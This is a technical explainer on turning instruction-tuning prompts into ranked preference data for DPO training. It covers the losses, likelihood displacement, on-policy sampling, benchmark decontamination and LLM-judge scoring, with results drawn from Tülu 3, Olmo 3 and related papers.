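# Building preference data from ranked model responses to instruction-tuning prompts

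## Instruction tuning, preference pairs and what training on them does

A large language model first learns from raw text. Given the start of a passage, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. At this stage the model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, which continued "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with the right name and then moved on to a governor, a gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Developers turn such a model into an assistant with further rounds of training, called post-training.

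The first round usually relies on an instruction-tuning mixture, a dataset of prompts and answers merged from many sources. A builder can reuse these prompts to create preference data by collecting several answers to each one and ranking them. The builder can then train the model to give the better answers more probability relative to the worse ones.

### One answer per prompt

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one mixture in full. Olmo 3 is a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data alongside them. The mixture for the smaller reasoning model holds 2,268,468 examples. About 753,000 are mathematics problems from a single source and 467,000 ask for Python programs. The rest include people's conversations with a chatbot, requests a model should refuse, and questions in many languages. Mixtures vary a good deal in size. *2 OLMo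 2 Furious* (2025) reports 939,104 prompts for OLMo 2, the previous generation, while *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an open recipe from Amazon that merged 17 public datasets into 9.01 million examples.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce these answers token by token. For one example the loss, the number that training tries to make small, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

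In what follows, $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, and $\theta$ is the model's weights. The model gives the whole answer probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. All logarithms are natural. Only the answer counts towards the loss. Chang and colleagues mask all text from users, system messages and tools, which leaves 27.0 billion of their 44.5 billion tokens in the loss.

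The SFT loss contains one answer to each prompt and has no term for bad answers. Probabilities sum to one, so raising this answer must lower something else, but nothing in the data marks which of the other possible answers are bad. A wrong answer that shares the right one's vocabulary, layout and tone can easily become more likely too. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) observed this in *ORPO*. They took a dataset of human comparisons between pairs of chatbot replies, trained a 350-million-parameter model on only the better replies, and tracked the probabilities of both. The two rose together, and some of the worse replies ended up more likely than the better ones. The model is tiny by present standards, but larger models are trained with the same loss.

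Adding more good answers does not fix this. The Olmo 3 mixture already repeats many mathematics and coding prompts up to 16 times, each time with a different solution, and SFT trains the model to imitate all these solutions equally.

Poor answers can help when they are paired with better ones. Ettinger and colleagues took a development version of their model that averaged 70.3 across ten benchmarks and gave it more SFT on answers from Qwen3 32B, a stronger model. The average fell to 64.5. They then paired the same answers with poor ones from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B and trained on the pairs. The average rose to 72.9, although the score on a test of following precise instructions dropped from 79.7 to 75.2. They guess that the model had already seen better answers than Qwen3 32B's, so copying those could not improve it further.

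### Pairs, ranked sets and chains

Suppose the prompt is "Why does bread go stale faster in the fridge?" and three answers come back:

- Answer A: "Cold speeds up a change in the starch, which forms crystals and makes the crumb firm. It happens fastest just above freezing, so keep bread at room temperature or freeze it."
- Answer B: "The starch in bread hardens faster in the fridge."
- Answer C: "Cold air holds no moisture, so the fridge sucks the bread dry."

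A is correct and useful. B is correct but thin. C is wrong, since bread goes stale in a sealed bag too.

The three answers and their order, A over B over C, make a ranked set. A ranked set may also include scores, such as 9, 6 and 2, and two answers may tie. A preference pair is the prompt with two of the answers, one marked chosen and the other rejected. This ranked set yields three possible pairs (A over B, B over C, A over C), and $n$ answers without ties yield $n(n-1)/2$. A preference chain lists three or more answers from worst to best, here C, B, A.

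B is the rejected response when paired with A and the chosen response when paired with C. "Chosen" means only that a response is better than the other one in its pair, so a dataset can be full of chosen responses that are not good. The quality gap is how much better the chosen response is than the rejected one, and it is wider for A over C than for A over B.

### From a comparison to a loss

Learning from pairs takes some rule that connects quality to choice. Most methods use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden score $r(x, y)$ and that the probability of $y_1$ beating $y_2$ is

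$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The sign $\succ$ means "beats", and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of one point gives a 73% chance of winning and a lead of three points gives 95%. Only the difference counts, so adding ten points to both scores changes nothing. (The Plackett-Luce model extends the idea to rankings of more than two.)

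Developers used to apply this in two steps. They trained a separate reward model to produce the scores, then used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high-scoring responses, with a penalty for straying from where it started. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one step is enough. The penalized problem has a known best solution: multiply the starting model's probability for each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, and rescale so that everything sums to one. Turned around, the same equation expresses the score through a log-ratio $h(y)$, which compares the probability that the model in training gives to a response with the probability that the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, gives to it:

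$$h(y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

$$r(x,y) = \beta\, h(y) + \text{a term that depends only on } x$$

That last term is very expensive to compute. But Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and there the term cancels. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), for one pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big)$$

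The chosen response is $y_w$ (the winner) and the rejected one is $y_l$ (the loser). The student model $\pi_\theta$ is the one being trained. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, normally of the SFT model the student starts from. A response's log-ratio is positive if the student gives it more probability than the reference does, and negative if less. The margin is $\beta$ times the difference between the two log-ratios. A smaller $\beta$ lets the student move further from the reference before the loss levels off.

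At the start, the student and reference are identical, so both log-ratios and the margin are zero, and the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$. If, after some training with $\beta = 0.1$, the chosen log-ratio is +2 and the rejected log-ratio is −3, the student gives the chosen response about 7.4 times its original probability and the rejected response about a twentieth of its original probability. The margin is then $0.1 \times (2 - (-3)) = 0.5$, the logistic function maps it to 0.622, and the loss is $-\log 0.622 = 0.474$.

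### A falling loss and a less likely answer

The gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and training steps the other way. Writing $m$ for the margin,

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

A step against this gradient pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ scales the step and is 0.5 at the start and 0.38 in the example above. It approaches 1 for pairs that the student ranks in the wrong order by a wide margin, so training concentrates on the student's mistakes. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

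Inside the bracket, the two responses carry equal weight and opposite signs. One unit lost on the chosen log-ratio therefore costs exactly as much as one unit lost on the rejected log-ratio gains. If both fall and the rejected response falls further, the loss still goes down. With $\beta = 0.1$:

| Case | Chosen log-ratio | Rejected log-ratio | Margin | Loss | Chosen probability, relative to reference |
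|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 1 |
| Chosen rises, rejected falls | +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 7.4 |
| Both fall | −2 | −7 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.14 |
| Both fall further | −4 | −14 | 1.0 | 0.313 | 0.02 |

The chosen response can become less likely during training, even though a term in the gradient pushes it up, because the same weights produce every response. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) derives the distribution that DPO converges to and proves that a training step raises a response's probability whenever the student underrates it compared with the data, so a response that always wins should keep rising. But the same analysis implies that the probability of a response absent from the data never changes, which amounts to assuming that each response moves independently. In a real network, pushing down answer C also pushes down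 text that resembles it, and answer A resembles C because both are about fridges and bread.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the effect likelihood displacement and reproduced it with just one prompt and one-token answers. When they trained a small model to favour "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average at its lowest point, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose. In another experiment, preference training meant to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests instead cut its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Displacement is harmless if the lost probability goes to equally good answers. Their theory predicts that the risk is highest when the model represents the chosen and rejected responses similarly.

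Training can also lower the probability of full-length chosen responses. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, trained a 410-million-parameter model on human comparisons. The log-probability of the chosen responses fell by 11.90 and that of the rejected responses by 26.35, so the gap between them grew by 14.45. Further training does not necessarily undo the drop. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, ran DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct for four passes over a set of Reddit summaries. Of the chosen responses whose probability fell in the first pass, 99.63% kept falling in all the others. The figure was 35.57% for a smaller model trained on other data.

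DPO can still improve a model, as the Olmo 3 gains show, but the loss curve is poor evidence of success. In the Reddit experiment, the trained model beat the model it started from in 51.8% of comparisons after one pass and in 34.7% after four. Ettinger and colleagues train for one pass. A builder who wants to know how the pairs affect the model has to log the probability of the chosen responses separately and test the model's output.

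### Where preference training sits

Lambert divides post-training into SFT, preference fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards the model for output that passes an automatic check, such as a correct final answer or a program that passes its tests. Olmo 3 uses the three in that order. On a subset of benchmarks, its small reasoning model averaged 70.1 after SFT and 72.7 after DPO. Reinforcement learning then raised the average to 74.1, compared with 71.9 when the team skipped DPO. These are single runs, so the smaller differences deserve some caution.

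Geng and Lambert (2026), in *Research in the Wild*, report that the weaker of two SFT models can become much stronger than the other after both are trained with DPO. It is therefore risky to finalize the SFT model before trying DPO on it with the preference pairs.

Not every current recipe follows this pattern. Rufus-Air has no DPO stage and goes from SFT to six rounds of reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding, instruction following and tool use. It trains on preferences in a final round, where a judge supplies the reward. A judge is a language model prompted to score or compare responses. Frontier recipes may also repeat stages. *What Broke & Why* (2026) cites DeepSeek-R1, which alternated SFT and reinforcement learning twice, with each stage producing material for the next.

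At first, people made the comparisons. In the pipeline that Rafailov and colleagues describe, the SFT model writes two answers and a human labeller picks one. Geng and Lambert report that Tülu 3, the open recipe that Olmo 3 builds on, drew its answers from a pool of 22 models and used GPT-4o to judge them. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the DPO data for Olmo 3's non-reasoning model include 125,000 pairs that GPT-4.1 judged and another 125,000 in which a fixed rule took the stronger model's answer as the better one.

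### The decisions in order

Someone who starts from an instruction-tuning mixture and wants preference data has six things to settle.

1. Prompts: which ones to reuse, and in what proportions. The Olmo 3 figures in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) list 302,406 chatbot conversations for SFT and 30,248 from the same source for DPO.
2. Candidates: which models write the answers, how many answers each prompt gets, and whether the student writes some of them itself. Responses from the student are on-policy, and all others are off-policy.
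3. Ranking: whether the order comes from people, a judge, a reward model, an automatic check or a rule about which model is stronger.
4. Pairing: which two answers to take from each ranked set, or whether to keep the whole order as a chain.
5. Filtering: what to throw out. For their reasoning models, Ettinger and colleagues removed chosen responses that claimed another model's identity but left the rejected ones alone, reasoning that a flawed rejected response may still make a useful contrast.
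6. Training: the loss, $\beta$, the learning rate, and the number of pairs. Ettinger and colleagues tuned the last of these like any other setting, because they found that stopping early mattered.

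## Choosing prompts and collecting candidate responses

Each prompt for preference data needs several answers and a ranking, so builders usually sample prompts from the instruction-tuning mixture instead of using all of it, add some new ones, and choose which models will answer them. The Allen Institute tested many of these choices one at a time for Tülu 3, its 2024 recipe. The Tülu 3 preference data remain a common reference point, and *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) includes them in a comparison of five widely used open datasets for DPO.

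### Reused prompts and new prompts

The Tülu 3 team gathered about 23.3 million prompts, nearly 22 million of them from a single mathematics dataset. They used 939,344 for supervised fine-tuning and roughly 425,000 for preference data, with many prompts used for both. According to *Tulu 3* (2024), the preference prompts produced 271,409 preference pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 334,302 for the 70-billion-parameter model.

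| Source of prompts | Pairs | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT mixture, one response from the student | 19,444 | yes | yes |
| SFT mixture, both responses from other models | 96,911 | yes | yes |
| Instructions from an older SFT mixture, with an added constraint | 65,530 | yes | yes |
| UltraFeedback, an existing preference dataset | 41,635 | yes | yes |
| Chatbot conversations that SFT had used | 17,207 | yes | yes |
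| Chatbot conversations that SFT had not used | 82,783 | no | yes |
| Chatbot conversations that contain a constraint | 10,792 | yes | yes |
| Synthetic prompts with constraints, from the SFT mixture | 19,890 | yes | no |

A constraint is a requirement that a program can check, such as a set number of paragraphs. Over half of the 8B model's preference pairs reuse a prompt from its supervised fine-tuning (SFT) mixture.

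Reusing SFT prompts seems to do little harm. The team compared a sample of 100,000 prompts used in SFT with unused prompts from the same datasets, and the unused prompts gave a slightly better model. But in another experiment, adding unused prompts to a mix with reused chatbot prompts lowered its benchmark average from 62.27 to 61.55. That drop is small, though larger than the 0.3-point change in the 8B model's average when the team changed only the random seed in SFT. The team's best mixes combine reused and unused prompts.

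Money for a larger dataset is better spent on new prompts than on more pairs from the same prompts. Scores on several benchmarks rose as the team added pairs with new prompts. They then tested whether adding pairs from the same prompts would also raise scores, using UltraFeedback, which has four responses to each of about 64,000 prompts and therefore six possible pairs per prompt. They trained on 64,000 pairs (one per prompt), 180,000 pairs and 383,000 pairs (nearly every possible pair). The largest set gave about the same average score as the smallest, with slightly lower scores in reading comprehension, school mathematics and chat.

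### Balancing the domains

The prompts for preference data need not follow the proportions of the SFT mixture, and in Tülu 3 they differ a great deal.

| Domain | SFT prompts | Share | Preference prompts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | 116,872 | 12% | 158,267 | 37% |
| Knowledge | 104,982 | 11% | 35,780 | 8% |
| Mathematics | 334,252 | 36% | 35,033 | 8% |
| Code | 142,275 | 15% | 14,200 | 3% |
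| Safety and refusals | 110,983 | 12% | 63,695 | 15% |
| Many languages | 100,000 | 11% | 32,210 | 8% |
| Precise instructions | 29,980 | 3% | 85,420 | 20% |

(The paper lists the same count, 26,356, for three unrelated preference sources, which may be a slip, so the right-hand shares are approximate.)

The team chose their mix by trial, starting with pairs on reused SFT prompts, adding one source at a time, and keeping what raised the average score or a skill they cared about. They dropped synthetic mathematics and coding pairs, which failed to improve even the benchmarks they targeted. Synthetic pairs about constraints raised the score on IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions.

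A domain's share of the prompts poorly predicts how much the model will improve in that domain. DPO raised the 8B model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 31.5 to 42.0, although mathematics makes up only 8% of the pool. The model's safety average fell from 93.1 to 87.2 despite the larger share of safety prompts, and its score on HumanEval, a test of short Python programs, fell from 86.2 to 83.9. The biggest gain was on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares the model's answers to 805 everyday requests with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 12.4% to 33.5%.

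An older comparison supports this. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained one 13-billion-parameter model with DPO on each of 14 preference datasets. Training on 6,949 mathematics pairs raised the reasoning score from 47.8 to 49.7 but the overall average by only 0.1. Training on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare two chatbots, lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. Ivison and colleagues suspect that the voters tended to prefer more toxic answers. If so, the ranking was as much at fault as the prompts, and adding safety prompts would help only if the ranking favoured safe answers.

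### Removing benchmark questions

Preference data can leak a benchmark into training just as SFT data can. Prompts from a cleaned mixture are already clean, but every new source needs its own check. The Tülu 3 team compared prompts and ignored answers, since builders often regenerate the answers anyway. Their test has three thresholds:

1. A token in a benchmark question matches if it lies in a run of eight tokens that also occurs in the training prompt.
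2. The question overlaps with that prompt if more than half of its tokens match.
3. A training dataset is contaminated if it overlaps with more than 2% of the questions in any benchmark.

The team discarded every dataset that was contaminated with their held-out benchmarks. If a dataset was contaminated with a benchmark they used during development, they discarded it when doing so didn't significantly reduce performance, and otherwise removed only the matching prompts.

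The overlaps were large. One popular coding dataset covered 70.7% of HumanEval. NuminaMath, a set of mathematics problems, covered 18.2% of MATH, and cleaning it removed 11.3% of its prompts. A public collection of a million real chatbot conversations covered 46.5% of AlpacaEval, presumably because people paste test questions into chatbots. Matching runs of tokens can catch a problem in which only the numbers differ, but it misses a thorough paraphrase. The team also tried comparing embeddings (numerical representations of a text's meaning), but could not tell a paraphrase from a question on a similar topic.

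### The answer already in the mixture

Once the prompts are settled, the cheapest candidate is the answer that came with each one. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, built a whole method, SPIN, on this answer. It needs no judge:

1. The student writes one answer to each prompt.
2. The student trains with the mixture's answer as chosen and its own answer as rejected.
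3. The trained model becomes the new student and the new reference, and the cycle repeats.

The loss is DPO's, with $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$ and the previous round's model, $\pi_t$, as the reference. If the mixture's answers follow a distribution $p_{\text{data}}$, the ideal result of a round is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

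Answers that the student gives less often than the mixture does become more likely. The process stops when the two distributions match, so the mixture limits how good the student can get.

Chen and colleagues tested SPIN on Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model already trained with SFT on a 200,000-dialogue mixture, and reused 50,000 prompts from that mixture. Over four rounds, the model's average on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16. The first round added 2.66 points, the second 1.32, and the last almost nothing. Its score on MT-Bench, where a judge marks conversations out of ten, rose from 5.94 to 6.78. More SFT on the same mixture gained less than 1%. After two rounds, SPIN also scored higher than DPO trained on about 62,000 pairs that GPT-4 had ranked.

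These results are from early 2024 and a weak student. The paper describes the chosen answers as human data, but OpenAI's models wrote the dialogues, so the student was learning from a stronger model. SPIN assumes that the mixture's answer is better than the student's. In the Olmo 3 experiment, imitating a stronger model's answers lowered the average, which suggests that this assumption can fail for a well-trained student. It is safer to rank the mixture's answer along with the others.

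There is also a theoretical reason to expect only modest gains over SFT. Pan and colleagues studied a close relative of SPIN, in which the chosen answers stay fixed and the student writes fresh rejected answers throughout training. When $\beta$ is small, the weight $\sigma(-m)$ is close to one half for every pair. The push against the rejected answers then averages out, because for a model's own samples

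$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = 0$$

This follows because probabilities sum to one. The remaining gradient is roughly the SFT gradient on the chosen answers, plus a weaker pull towards the reference model. In their test on UltraFeedback prompts, SFT on the chosen answers scored 35.8 on AlpacaEval 2 and 79.5 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The version with rejected answers scored 37.6 and 79.7. Part of this argument may not apply to SPIN, because its rejected answers come from the previous round's model and stop being the student's own samples as soon as training changes the student.

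*From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026) found a similarly small gain when training a model to answer in keeping with Islamic ethical and legal traditions. Seven experts ran each prompt through three models and kept it only if at least one answer was unacceptable, a direct way to find prompts where a student model has something to learn. They then prepared a better answer. In blind comparisons on 150 new prompts, assessors preferred the model trained on these answers with SFT to the baseline by 51.3% to 14.4%. The team then added 5,400 pairs, each matching an expert's answer with an unacceptable one. Assessors preferred the resulting model to the SFT model by 28.0% to 20.9%, a difference that could well be due to chance (p = .166).

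### A pool of other models

For most prompts, Tülu 3 drew four models at random from a pool of 22, which ranged from InternLM2.5 1.8B and Falcon 7B to Qwen2.5 72B and GPT-4o. Different models make different mistakes, so the four answers are likely to differ in substance, and the best can be much better than what the student could write. A builder can also reuse the answers for another student.

A pool of models becomes outdated, however. The Tülu 3 mix beat the original UltraFeedback data by 1.8 points for the 8B model and by 3.3 points for the 70B model. The team guessed that the 70B student was already more capable than most of the models that wrote UltraFeedback's answers. They also used their own pipeline to generate new answers and rankings for the prompts in three existing datasets. The new versions worked better than the originals, but the experiment does not separate the effect of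 newer models from that of a newer judge.

Changing the prompt can also produce a worse response. For the 19,890 synthetic constraint pairs, GPT-4o rewrote each prompt to relax one of its constraints. The response to the relaxed prompt did not satisfy the original prompt, so it became the rejected response for the original. The ranking is known in advance, and the two responses can be equally fluent.

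### Several samples from the student

The student can supply all the candidates. To get different answers from one model, a builder samples with a temperature, a number that divides the model's raw token scores before they become probabilities. A low temperature makes the answers nearly identical, and a high one makes unlikely tokens, including bad ones, more common. *SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) used 0.7 for its main experiments and also discarded the least likely tokens at each step. *InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used 0.8.

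Raising the temperature is a poor way to get more varied responses. Li and Khashabi sampled four responses to each of 60,000 prompts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained a student model on the best and worst of each four. The student's average score on eight benchmarks fell from 60.21 at temperature 1 to 59.44 at 2 and 58.83 at 3. Explicitly asking Llama for a different answer led to an even lower average, 58.27. With both methods, the more varied responses were also lower in quality.

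Sampling more answers per prompt raises the expected quality of the best one, but with diminishing returns. If the scores of a student's answers follow a normal distribution, the best of two lies on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, the best of four 1.03, the best of eight 1.42 and the best of sixteen 1.77. Each doubling also doubles the number of responses to generate and score. Four or five samples per prompt is common in the work described here, and five answers to each of 60,000 prompts makes 300,000 responses. The student's answers also go out of date when the SFT model changes, unlike answers from a pool of models.

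### Why on-policy responses help

DPO's ideal solution rescales the reference model's probabilities, so a response that starts with almost no probability will usually end with almost none, however good it is. Lowering the probability of a bad response that the student would never have written also changes little. Changing the probabilities of the student's own samples directly affects its output, because these are responses it already produces.

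To measure how well responses fit the student, Wang and colleagues used an index based on the average probability the student assigns to each token. On-policy responses usually score above 0.9 and off-policy responses below 0.6. Because the difference compounds over every token, a whole off-policy response can be far less likely than one of the student's own.

*P$^2$-DPO* (2026), which concerns models that read images as well as text, makes the stronger claim that the gradient vanishes when the reference model gives the chosen response almost no probability. The log-ratio has that probability in its denominator, so it would become enormous and $\sigma(-m)$ would fall to zero. But the student and the reference are identical when training starts, so the weight $\sigma(-m)$ is one half for every pair, however unlikely its responses. The gradient can fade only after training has made the chosen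 response much more likely relative to the reference, which is partly the aim.

The experiments are hard to compare because "on-policy data" has several meanings. In the Tülu 3 comparison, one of the two responses came from the student. Training on such pairs worked better than training on a fully off-policy dataset with the same prompts, yet they make up only 7% of the final 8B mix. In other experiments, the student writes both responses. In *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, the 9-billion-parameter EuroLLM improved in 10 of 14 settings when trained on its own responses. When trained on responses from the 3-billion-parameter Aya, it gained at most 1.7 points and often nothing. The paper attributes this difference to the source of the data rather than its quality, but Aya is a third of EuroLLM's size, so quality may explain part of the result.

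Li and Khashabi held the training method fixed and changed only the source of both responses. Compared with off-policy data, on-policy data raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's win rate by 5.72 points on mathematics prompts and 7.02 on coding prompts, but lowered it by 2.85 on creative writing and 3.29 on personal recommendations. All four categories come from AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, so each figure is based on a small sample. The pattern is plausible, though, because one model's samples can include both right and wrong solutions to a problem but are unlikely to cover many styles of story.

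### When on-policy responses stop helping

Much depends on the student's earlier training. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, trained three models on UltraFeedback prompts, with either the dataset's own responses or the student's. The figures are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Student | Start | Off-policy round | On-policy round | Off-policy, then on-policy |
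|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 | 40.6 |
| Zephyr 7B after SFT | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 | 33.3 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 4.9 |

Llama had already been through Meta's full post-training and gained three times as much from its own responses as from the dataset's. For Zephyr, the model that SPIN started from, the dataset's responses worked better at first and its own worked better afterwards. Sun and colleagues infer that training has two stages, in which a model first needs varied examples to learn what people prefer and later needs good examples close to its own output. Wang and colleagues found the same split, with a lightly trained Mistral model learning more from the answers of Qwen2.5 72B than from its own, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it learned more from their own. On-policy data may therefore not be best in the first round for a fresh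 SFT model.

Pan and colleagues go further and warn that too much on-policy data is very likely to make training unstable. They cite Tülu 3 and *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), but both support a milder conclusion. The Tülu 3 comparison favours on-policy data. Deng and colleagues found that the new pairs the student generated during training were partly redundant, and that using a selected quarter of them gave a result roughly 3% better. Li and Khashabi varied the on-policy share and saw no clear pattern in how much the results fluctuated. Where these experiments found harm, it was a lower score, as with Phi-2, rather than a training run that broke down.

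There are good reasons to expect that harm. A weak student's chosen responses will be weak, because its ability limits its best answer. Samples from one model often begin with the same words, and similar pairs carry the highest risk of likelihood displacement. These pairs are also hard to rank. Deng and colleagues took the pairs that one reward model scored furthest apart and rescored them with another of similar accuracy, which often gave the two responses similar scores.

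### Blends

A moderate share of on-policy responses avoids most of these problems. Pan and colleagues replaced some rejected responses with the student's own and left the rest of the data off-policy. When the chosen responses were good, a 10% share raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 34.5 to 39.4, and a 20% share raised it to 39.2. When the chosen responses were poor, a 10% share raised it only from 25.8 to 27.7. Li and Khashabi mixed the two sources equally and kept the number of pairs constant. For the Tülu 3 8B model after SFT, off-policy data alone scored 14.23, on-policy data alone 15.17, and the blend 20.64. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the scores were 27.87, 27.28 and 29.41. An even split did better than the other ratios they tried.

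Wang and colleagues combine the two sources within a single response. A stronger model writes the first two, four or eight tokens, and the student completes the answer at a temperature of 0.6, lower than usual, to keep the text close to its typical output. The idea came from a test in which the score of a response's first 100 tokens correlated at 0.81 with the score of the whole. That figure is inflated because some responses were shorter than 100 tokens, which made their two scores identical. Still, the stronger model's opening tokens raised the scores of the finished responses, and students trained on these responses did better than those trained on purely on-policy or purely off-policy data.

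## Ranking the responses

There are four ways to rank the candidate responses: a judge can score each one, a judge can compare them with one another, a reward model can score them, or, for some prompts, a program can check them. The choice of method determines how much the labels cost and which mistakes they contain.

### A judge that scores each response

UltraFeedback is the best-known dataset ranked by scoring. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, built it as follows:

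1. They collected 63,967 prompts from six public datasets.
2. For each prompt they drew four models at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from Alpaca 7B to GPT-4. They gave each model a randomly chosen principle to follow, such as honesty, to make the responses more varied.
3. GPT-4 read the prompt with all four responses and marked each from 1 to 5 on one aspect, with a written reason. The aspects were instruction following, truthfulness, honesty (whether a response admits uncertainty where it should) and helpfulness.

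The instructions defined each mark. GPT-4 saw the four responses together when it scored each aspect, so that its standard would not shift between them. In a separate pass, it read each response alone and gave it one overall score. Reward models trained on the two kinds of score did about equally well on three sets of human comparisons. On a fourth, the model trained on aspect scores was right 65.2% of the time, compared with 62.0% for the model trained on overall scores. The difference could come from scoring aspects separately or from showing the responses together, because the experiment changed both.

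GPT-4's verdicts match human verdicts about as often as human verdicts match each other. On 400 pairs, GPT-4's verdicts matched those of individual annotators 59.7% of the time. Chance agreement is 33% because a tie is a third possible verdict. The three annotators, all students, agreed with one another 54.7% to 58.1% of the time, and GPT-4's verdicts matched their majority vote 68.6% of the time.

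### From aspect scores to a ranking

Averaging the four marks gives each response one score. Suppose a fourth answer, D, joins the three about stale bread, and that D is detailed but contains a false claim. A judge might mark them like this:

| Answer | Instructions | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct and useful | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| B, correct but thin | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4.0 |
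| D, detailed, partly false | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4.0 |
| C, wrong | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |

A ranks first, B and D tie, and C ranks last, so five of the six possible pairs have a clear winner. Although B and D tie, one is more truthful and the other more helpful. A builder who cares more about truthfulness could give it more weight.

Four whole-number marks allow only 17 different averages, so ties are common. *TODO* (2024) reports equal scores in 17.0% of UltraFeedback's pairs and in 12.1% of the pairs in its "binarized" version, which keeps one pair per prompt. If a tied pair stays in the data, one response is still labeled "chosen". Under the Bradley-Terry model, two equally good responses should have a margin of zero, but the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so the student learns a preference that isn't in the judge's scores. The simplest remedy is to drop tied pairs.

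Researchers still use UltraFeedback's data, although most of its 17 models are obsolete. *MAPES* (November 2026) starts with the binarized version and keeps 43,080 pairs in which the ratings are complete, the chosen response is preferred overall and the length is not excessive. In 5,417 of these pairs, the chosen response did not score higher than the rejected one on any of the four aspects.

### Finer scores

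Newer pipelines, including Tülu 3, often keep UltraFeedback's procedure and replace the models and the judge. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, used Qwen3 235B, an open-weight model, to judge responses from a pool of 30 models. It scores each response separately on each aspect and outputs a single digit. Instead of taking the digit itself, they compute

$$s = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k\,p_k$$

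Here $p_k$ is the probability the judge gives to the digit $k$, rescaled so that the five probabilities sum to one. If the judge gives 4 a probability of 0.6 and 5 a probability of 0.4, the score is 4.4. They compared this with whole-number marks on 60,829 pairs in which one response already carried the label "preferred":

| Type of score | Agrees with label | Tie | Disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability-weighted | 76.7% | 0% | 23.3% |
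| Whole number | 75.4% | 14.7% | 9.9% |
| Probability-weighted, after written reasoning | 73.5% | 11.3% | 15.2% |
| Whole number, after written reasoning | 73.4% | 12.1% | 14.5% |

The last column is the remainder. Melikidze and colleagues chose the first method because it agreed with the labels most often, left no ties and ran about 15 times as fast as judging with reasoning. Written reasoning made the judge overconfident. For 88.4% of prompts, it put all its probability on a single digit for every aspect of both responses, so the finer scores became whole numbers again.

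The last column is a reason to be cautious about finer scores. If the percentages are shares of all pairs, as the paper's definition implies, finer scores replaced most of the ties with labels that contradict the reference. Breaking the ties in the second row at random would bring agreement to 82.7%. A builder with pairs to spare may get cleaner labels by using whole-number scores and discarding the ties.

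### A judge that compares

A judge can also choose between two responses without scoring them. *MallowsPO* (2024) reproduces a widely available prompt for this, which instructs GPT-4 to weigh qualities such as accuracy, depth and level of detail, briefly explain its assessment, and then answer A, B or C, where C is a tie. A third method is to show the judge all the responses and ask for a ranked list.

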